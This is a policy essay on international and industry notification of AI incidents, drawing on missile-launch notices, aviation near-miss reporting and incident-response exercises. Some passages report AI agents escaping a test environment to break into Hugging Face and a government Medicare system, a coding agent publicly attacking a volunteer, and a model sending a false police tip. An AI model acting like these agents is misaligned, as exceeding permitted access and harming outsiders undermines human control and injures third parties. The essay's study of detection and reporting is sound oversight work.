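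A missile launch notice reassures the recipient that there is no need to react. A notice of an agent test has to prompt the recipient to react if the agent turns up outside the test, since that means it is doing something the lab didn't intend. The sender also promises to write again, because an agent, unlike a missile in flight, may keep going after the test was due to finish. That promise departs from the 1988 agreement, which lets the sender cancel a launch without telling anyone.

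Such a notice might have shortened the confusion after OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, though it wouldn't have kept them out. OpenAI took four days to connect Hugging Face's announcement with its own agents. A response team that held a notice of OpenAI's test could have called OpenAI on the first day. This assumes that someone at the team thought to check, and that the agents attacked from addresses on the list.

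Labs run too many tests to announce each one, so a notice would have to cover a series of tests, and labs would give notice only for the riskiest series. Exempting tests that are meant to have no internet access would be risky, because OpenAI's test environment wasn't supposed to have open access either. It would be safer to base the threshold on what the agents could do if they got out, regardless of how confident the lab is that they can't.

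Announced windows could also provide cover for a real attack. Alberque and colleagues note that the India-Pakistan agreement allows several launches in one window, which raises the fear that a country could hide a surprise attack among its tests. A hacker who learned the dates of a lab's test could attack during it and hope that the victim blamed the lab. Asking recipients to treat every attack as real removes most of the benefit to the hacker, though investigators may still look at the wrong company first.

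A lab may also worry about what a notice reveals. China has avoided a launch-notice agreement with the United States, possibly because it fears that American intelligence would learn from each notice when to watch. Rival labs would be just as keen to know that a competitor had a new model ready for testing. As the 1988 agreement suggests, a lab could leave out whatever the recipient doesn't need. A response team needs the dates, the addresses and a telephone number, but not the model's name or test scores.

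### Reaching the person on duty

Norway's letter had to pass from an embassy to the foreign ministry, then perhaps to the defence ministry, the early-warning command and the radar crew. If each of the four handovers worked 90% of the time, the notice would reach the crew only about two times in three. Norway also told the embassies that no reply was necessary, and so gave up its best chance of learning that the letter had gone missing.

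An acknowledgement from the embassy wouldn't have solved this, because it would have shown only that the first recipient had the letter. The sender needs an acknowledgement from the people who will see the event. For an AI test, or a warning about an agent that has already escaped, those people are the staff on duty watching for attacks. The notice should also begin with what is different this time. A Russian official who had read about hundreds of small Norwegian rockets might have paid more attention to a heading such as "Much larger rocket than usual".

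A shorter route for notices also helps. The centres in Washington and Moscow have their own translators and experts, and they carry notices under most of the two countries' arms agreements. This regular use keeps the staff in practice and means that a fault in the link will probably show up on a quiet day rather than during a crisis.

American links with China have a poorer record. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, with 48 hours' notice required for non-emergency calls, and added a procedure for crisis notices in 2015. Some calls have gone well, but many attempts to use the two countries' hotlines have failed. Alberque and colleagues give several reasons, including the Communist Party's insistence on political control over direct contact with the United States. A junior officer in Beijing may therefore not be free to answer a call, even when the line is working.

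Routine use isn't enough either. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, even during periods of conflict, yet India didn't call in March 2022. The exchange is required on a set date, whereas the call depended on someone's judgment in an emergency. Contact points for AI incidents would therefore benefit from both a scheduled exchange, such as a monthly count of incidents, and a rule that a specific official must call within an hour when an agent has acted in the other country.

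### When silence looks worse

China tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024, its first such test since 1980, and notified several countries beforehand, including the United States. Alberque and colleagues think China gave notice because the launch was so unusual and it feared its neighbours' reaction. French Polynesia still complained that nobody had told it.

On 6 July 2026 China fired a missile from a submarine into the South Pacific, its first launch of this kind into international waters according to *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026). A State Department official complained that China had notified the United States only a few hours ahead and without details (Washington Times, 2026). China had also warned ships and aircraft, and those warnings were informative enough for Liang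 (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, to conclude that China had cancelled a second launch.

The United States and forty other countries responded on 11 August by calling for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches. They argued in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, published by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, that regular notices "do not constrain any nation's military development". According to nonproliferation.eu, China's ambassador dismissed the statement as political and said that China's earlier voluntary notices didn't oblige it to send more. Fear of criticism can evidently lead a government to give notice, but the notice may not be timely or useful.

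AI companies have even less incentive to warn other governments, because an agent's actions may be harder to detect than a missile launch. Satellites and radar will detect a long-range missile whether or not its owner has announced it, so the owner gains little from secrecy, and silence may look threatening. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. But an agent that logs in to a foreign agency's system with a valid password may leave no unusual trace. Services Australia hadn't noticed the Medicare breach, so OpenAI would have faced no immediate consequences for saying nothing.

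An AI agreement would therefore need a substitute for the satellites. Reliable identifiers for agents would help, as would protection for employees who report what their company has left out. Without such a substitute, a government that receives no notices can't tell whether its neighbours' agents are behaving well. It also can't easily check the notices it does receive, whereas a radar operator can compare a launch notice with the missile's path.

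Governments also control launches in a way they don't control agents. They own the missiles and generally license private rockets, so they know about launches in advance. When an agent escapes, a government usually finds out from the company, if at all. A treaty that obliged only governments to notify would add the government's delay to the company's, so the company should still notify the affected agency directly and copy both governments.

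### Deciding which AI incidents cross the line

Most AI incidents don't need a foreign government's attention, so officials would need a way to pick out the few that do. Gomez and colleagues designed their eight criteria for this purpose. An assessor works through them in order and reaches one of three outcomes:

- "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response. An incident qualifies if it is on the short list that always triggers immediate action, such as a developer losing control of its model. It also qualifies if the harm reaches level 4 on a five-level scale and is spreading across borders.
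- "Alert" means that countries should share information or offer help. This covers near-misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere, and cross-border incidents with less severe harm.
- "Discard" means that no international response is needed.

One criterion is whether permanent damage in one country will affect other countries. The assessor considers in turn whether anyone can contain the problem, regain control, repair the technical damage and restore society to its earlier state.

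Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible criteria and kept those that recurred in the rules for fields such as public health, finance and cybersecurity. For each of their ten test incidents, they asked which criterion would have triggered a response, and on the basis of what evidence available at the time. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change. They classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

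One of the two alerts involved an AI coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Nobody had identified the operator or the model. "Alert" seems the right classification because the harm to one person was limited, but other countries might have been hosting the same agent.

The severity test is less convincing. Gomez and colleagues classified both the combined Grok images and a case of psychological harm to chatbot users as "escalate". But they found that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm, because the scale doesn't describe distress or loss of dignity well. Their rule therefore seems to require a lower outcome unless the assessor overrides the scale. Two governments could easily disagree about such cases.

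The developer is also better placed to judge the first criterion, whether AI helped cause the event. OpenAI could answer this for the Medicare breach as soon as it read its logs, but Services Australia would have seen only an intrusion. The framework helps by allowing for different levels of confidence, but a duty to report unexplained incidents, like the one in the 1971 agreement, would help more.

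The Medicare breach would probably be rated "escalate" if an agent breaking into a foreign government's system counts as a loss of control, and "alert" if it doesn't. Australia would hear about it either way. The broker's forty cancelled bookings, which affected one country, would be rated "discard".

### What governments have promised so far

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

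The agreement has much the same gaps as the Hague Code, which has no deadline and lacks several of the countries whose missiles worry their neighbours most. The signers could fix the first gap by agreeing on a time limit, a short form and a telephone number for each member. The second gap is harder to fix. The companies that signed can still send alerts from the United States, but the American government hasn't promised to pass any on.

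An agreement between the United States and China might matter more, since companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. The 1988 agreement shows that rivals can exchange useful warnings without trusting each other much. For now, an urgent AI warning between Washington and Beijing would probably have to go through a general diplomatic channel or one of the existing hotlines, despite their problems. A sensible first step might be a duty to report one kind of event, such as an agent run from one country breaking into the other's critical infrastructure. Both governments would want that warning, if only to learn that the intrusion wasn't an attack. They might not believe it, though, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also claim that its agent had acted by itself.

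On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a much broader proposal, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends shared international collections of incident reports. These would help governments spot patterns but wouldn't get a warning to Canberra overnight.

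Governments wrote the nuclear accident convention in five months, so a year could be enough for a notification agreement on AI. But fallout from Chernobyl had just crossed Europe, and the IAEA already existed to receive the notices. AI has no comparable agency with a contact point that answers day and night, so negotiators would have to create one or assign the job to an existing body. In the meantime, national response teams could exchange warnings directly, since most already have one another's telephone numbers.

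## Testing the protocol and getting people to use it

A phone number on a contact list may be years out of date, and the only way to find out is to call it. The rest of the protocol needs testing too. Even with good triggers and a sensible schedule, the broker may discover during an emergency that the only person who can pause the agent is on a plane. Planted events, unannounced calls and joint exercises can expose most of these faults beforehand.

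### Planted events and unannounced calls

Planting a test case shows whether the monitor raises an alert. To test the whole protocol, the broker has to let the event run until a notice reaches someone outside the company. Suppose a manager at the broker and one person at the carrier secretly set up forty dummy bookings. At 02:00 on a Sunday, a script logs in with a password the agent shouldn't have and cancels the bookings. The two organisers record when the alert fires, when somebody opens it, when that person decides to notify the carrier, and when the carrier's night desk gets the call. They also check whether the notice gave the night desk enough information to restore the right bookings.

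Real clinics should never receive a test notice. The people who might receive one should agree beforehand to take part, without knowing the date. The manager needs a code word that ends the test, in case the night desk starts ringing hospitals or a real incident begins.

Unannounced calls take less effort. Once a month, somebody should ring the duty number at a random hour, ask for the person who can stop the agent, and time how long it takes to reach that person. A receptionist might answer in ten seconds and then spend two hours looking for an engineer. They should also send a test email, which would have revealed that Services Australia's staff checked their inbox for security tips only once a day.

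### How much sixty successes prove

Suppose the broker plants 60 events in a year and notifies the right people on time in every case. If the protocol fails with probability *p* each time, and the failures are independent, the chance of 60 successes is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a good run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

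A perfect record in 60 tests is still compatible with a protocol that fails about one time in 20. After a perfect record, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so the broker would need about 300 successes in a row to bring it down to 1%. A single late notice among the 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7%.

The timing of the tests also matters. An office that works 40 hours a week is empty 76% of the time. If only six of the 60 events happened at night or on a weekend, the upper bound for those hours is 39%.

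The calculation also applies only to events like the planted ones. Staff who write their own tests tend to choose problems they have already prepared for, so the broker should ask the carrier to design some of the tests. The incidents of 2026 are another good source, because they include events few people would have thought to test for, such as an agent filling in a police tip form.

### Joint exercises

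In 2024 CISA ran its first tabletop exercise on AI incidents. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours talking through an invented cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. The aims were to find opportunities for sharing information, assess the participants' response procedures and identify weaknesses. CISA planned to put the lessons into a playbook, then test it in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA announced these aims and plans but did not report anything that had gone wrong.

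The exercise dealt with incidents that endanger an AI system, the systems it enables or creates, or the information stored on them. The forty cancellations wouldn't qualify, because nobody attacked the broker's agent and the carrier's booking system doesn't depend on it. An exercise for control incidents should instead begin with a stranger's complaint and an agent that appears to be working normally.

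Cyber Storm, the US government's largest cybersecurity exercise, provides more evidence on how people behave. In the April 2024 edition, more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations and 11 partner countries responded from their own workplaces to an invented attack through badly configured cloud services. It lasted three days and didn't involve AI agents, but many of the problems described in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) concerned notification:

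- Some organisations had no agreed process for whom to contact, when, or what to share.
- Many had trouble finding the right person at other organisations, so they didn't always coordinate with them.
- Some discovered that their main means of communication had stopped working and that they had no recorded backup.
- Players who reported an incident received no follow-up, so they couldn't see what reporting had achieved.
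- Cloud providers ran a simulated help desk but received far fewer questions than they had expected. Many customers bought through resellers and had no direct contact at the provider.

An operator that buys its agent through a reseller could easily have the same problem reaching the developer. CISA and other agencies also scored the exercise's invented attack as "high", while a White House coordination group thought it should realistically have been "severe".

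CISA organised the exercise and wrote the report, which draws on observers' notes and participants' feedback. The report doesn't measure how often each problem occurred. Some organisations hadn't discovered their part of the attack by the end of the exercise, which may explain why some didn't contact the help desk.

The broker, the carrier, the clinic and the developer could run a smaller version in an afternoon. The organiser might cut off email, remove the usual decision-maker and reveal halfway through that a second copy of the agent is still running. Afterwards, everyone would compare timelines. If the broker's notes show a warning at 14:10 and the clinic's notes first mention it at 15:30, they would know to look for the fault between those two entries.

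### What developers disclose about their arrangements

Outsiders know little about whether developers run such drills. The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and five responded. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, reported running a full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. OpenAI described on-call rotations and an ability to withdraw a model worldwide, which it had used on a faulty GPT-4o update. Anthropic pointed to its published policies.

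These answers are weak evidence of how well a company would perform. The Institute relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies tell it, so a developer that drills every month but doesn't mention it looks the same as one that never drills. Despite its answer about drills, Z.ai received an overall grade of D− and has no published safety framework.

In the survey, OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify authorities if testing showed that a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. The question was about risk found in testing, so the answer doesn't show that OpenAI lacked a plan for notifying anyone after an incident.

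The index is more useful for tracking change. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. By June 2026 Anthropic had published one that includes an incident commander, a response team and reports to authorities by the legal deadlines. Anthropic connects the framework to California's law and the EU's AI Act, so legal duties probably contributed to it. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach. Six weeks later an Anthropic model sent the false police tip, which the company took more than two months to find. The tip probably wasn't serious enough for the framework to cover, but the delay shows that outsiders can learn little from a published plan about how well a company detects incidents.

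### Five measures

An operator can track its performance with five figures. Each of them can look good for the wrong reason.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the agent's action to the operator's discovery | It leaves out events that nobody has found |
| Notification delay | Time from discovery until each recipient is told | An average can hide one clinic that heard a week late |
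| Share of notices acknowledged | Notices confirmed by someone able to act, divided by notices sent | Automatic replies may count as confirmations |
| False notices | Notices about events that turned out not to be real, divided by all notices | Zero may mean that the operator waits for proof |
| Incidents first learned of from outsiders | Those incidents, divided by all known incidents | It falls if complaining becomes harder |

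Planted events fix the problem with the first measure, because the operator knows exactly when each one began and can count those it missed. Suppose the broker plants 20 events. It finds 15 after half an hour each and two after three days, and misses the other three. The average delay for the 17 it found is about nine hours, but none of the actual delays was close to that. It is more informative to report that the broker found 75% of the events within an hour and missed 15%.

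### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of them people find and report. Suppose an operator has 100 control incidents and near-misses in one year, and its staff find and report 20% of them. The next year it has 80, and staff find and report 50%. Reports double from 20 to 40 even though there were fewer events.

Planted events allow a rough estimate of how many real events occurred, which nobody can see directly. Suppose staff reported 20 real events in the first year and 40 in the second. If they also found and reported 20% of the planted events in the first year and 50% in the second, dividing the reports by those shares gives 100 real events in the first year and 80 in the second. This works only if planted events are about as easy to spot as real ones.

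Matias and Zhang point out that the number of known incidents rose in 2026 partly because OpenAI's disclosure led other developers to look for them. If a manager offers a bonus for fewer reports, the number of reports will probably fall whether or not the agents behave better. A rise in the share of reports that describe near-misses is more encouraging than a drop in reports, as is a fall in the share of incidents that outsiders notice first.

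Governments can also test whether their own systems work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries on whether they have an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near-misses, arrangements for sharing information, and published records of specific incidents received or handled since 2024. The published records are the best evidence that a system works, because a government can open a channel that nobody uses.

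### Why people stay silent

A company that reports an incident may attract a regulator, lower its share price or give evidence to people who want to sue it. Pustozerova and colleagues add that companies may fear exposing trade secrets. The engineer who made the mistake may be embarrassed or afraid of losing their job. Participants in the Cyber Storm exercise said that executives and lawyers sometimes restricted reporting to limit liability and damage to reputation. They saw no clear reward for reporting and no penalty for failing to report, though the exercise left out legal duties that weren't yet in force.

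A company that cares only about money will report an incident when that costs less than it expects to lose by staying silent. Suppose it expects a report to cost $3 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and expects to lose $10 million if it stays silent and someone finds out. It will report if the chance of being found out exceeds 30%. Legal protection that cut the cost of reporting to $1 million would lower that threshold to 10%, as would penalties that raised the cost of being caught to $30 million. Better ways to trace agents would also help by making discovery more likely. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, wouldn't be enough if that were the only cost of being caught, because silence would still cost less than reporting even if discovery were certain.

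Confidential filing makes reporting less risky for companies. New York will exempt incident reports under its RAISE Act from the state's public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). But other operators and researchers learn nothing from those reports unless the state passes the lessons on. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or regularly reporting trends to oversight bodies. Pustozerova and colleagues would replace narratives with categories broad enough to contain several reports each. This protects the companies, but a carrier learns much less from "unauthorised access" than from "the agent found a password in an old email".

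Limits on using reports as evidence, such as CIRCIA's, make it harder for victims and regulators to prove what a company knew. But if courts can still use the logs and emails behind a report, a company can't keep a damaging fact out of evidence by reporting it.

Penalties for delay can also discourage companies from looking for incidents and encourage unnecessary notices. A commentary in Independent Australia proposes giving credit to organisations that find, contain, promptly report and correct a problem, while treating concealment differently. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) similarly suggests liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators for companies that disclose near-misses. A credit might mean a smaller fine for the same event, so that a company does better by finding its own mistakes than by waiting for a victim to report them.

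The easiest way to get people to report more is to reply when they do. Some Cyber Storm participants said they would be more likely to report if the government communicated with them in return.

### How aviation protects near-miss reports

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an unclear instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly so that one airline's near-miss could warn the others.

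A pilot who makes a mistake sends a report to NASA, which can't fine anyone. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* explains how pilots who report are protected. NASA returns the strip of the form that identifies the pilot and doesn't keep a copy. The aviation regulator, the FAA, waives fines for inadvertent violations that the pilot reports within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

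For AI agents, a body with no power to punish could receive reports of failed logins and blocked payments, remove the names and publish the lessons. TinyFish compares the aviation system with SAFE, an AI industry scheme that still lacks most of these features. SAFE's reports go to the industry alliance itself, removing identities is only a design principle so far, and companies that disclose have no legal protection.

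Several differences limit how far the aviation model transfers. A pilot's mistake also endangers the pilot, but the broker loses nothing when a clinic's delivery disappears. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that reporting systems may work better for risks that reporters share an interest in reducing, or when combined with safe harbours, which legally protect those who meet certain conditions. There are also too few frontier developers for them to be anonymous, as pilots can be.

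Repeat offences are harder to define too. One fault in a model may cause 200 near-misses a day. If the second near-miss ended the protection, no developer could rely on it, but without any limit a developer could report the fault once and never fix it. A sensible compromise is to protect the developer until an agreed repair date.

The system is also too slow to replace a first notice. A report that arrives ten days later without a name on it may prevent the next accident, but it can't help a clinic that needs supplies this week. Protected reporting of this kind therefore suits near-misses, while incidents that affect outsiders still need direct notices. EU aviation law combines protection for reporters with a legal duty to report, which some people worry such protection would undermine. Pustozerova and colleagues cite Regulation 376/2014, which covers both compulsory and voluntary reports,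 requires identities to be removed and takes a non-punitive approach to reporters.

### Whether protection lets companies escape responsibility

A badly written law could let a company break into a hospital's system, file a report and avoid punishment. The aviation system prevents this by excluding accidents and deliberate violations from protection, and an AI law could exclude any event that harmed an outsider. It could also protect only companies that had notified everyone affected, preserved the logs and told the truth. Victims would keep the right to sue, and the regulator could still order a repair.

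This answer works well for near-misses but less well for recklessness. A pilot who drifts off course has usually made an honest mistake, but a company that switches off an agent's safeguards to save money has made a choice, even if it didn't intend the result. Investigators would have to decide whether an incident came from a mistake or a choice, and the company would have a strong incentive to call it an accident.

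GovAI's policy brief partly addresses this by recommending a trial of safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports, along with independent investigations of serious incidents and near-misses. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix failures and share the lessons, and someone would check that they had made the changes. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, but nobody outside the company had to examine it because the EU doesn't currently require independent investigations.

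GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. Existing reporting laws have therefore had little success, so an experiment would put little at risk and is easier to justify. It makes sense to start with a trial because AI companies may not behave as aircraft pilots have. The trial could protect reports of one type of near-miss, such as an agent using a password it wasn't given, to test whether those reports increase more than reports of other types. If companies mostly report trivial events, or keep reporting the same fault without fixing it, the government can let the protection lapse.

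### Protecting staff who speak up

Protecting a company does little to protect an engineer whose manager wants to keep an incident quiet. Staff need a way to report incidents without going through their manager, and some assurance that they won't lose their jobs for doing so. But staff may also disclose information their employer has good reason to keep secret, such as a flaw that attackers could still use.

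OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, first reported on 1 October 2026, shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026, carried by ABC News) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

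The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the three researchers' open letter, Balesni carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

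OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. In their letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three express concern that communications about the dismissals "have made our former colleagues afraid to speak". This could be true even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who don't know which disclosures are allowed may avoid allowed ones too. But this evidence comes from three people who had already left and were in a dispute with the company. An anonymous staff survey by an outside body would be better evidence, as would a count of internal safety reports before and after 1 October.

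A company that works with outside investigators can reduce this uncertainty by writing down what staff may share, with whom, and who can approve unclear cases within a day. It could then test the arrangement, as it tests the duty telephone, by having an outside investigator ask an engineer for a sensitive log and checking whether the engineer knows whom to ask for approval.
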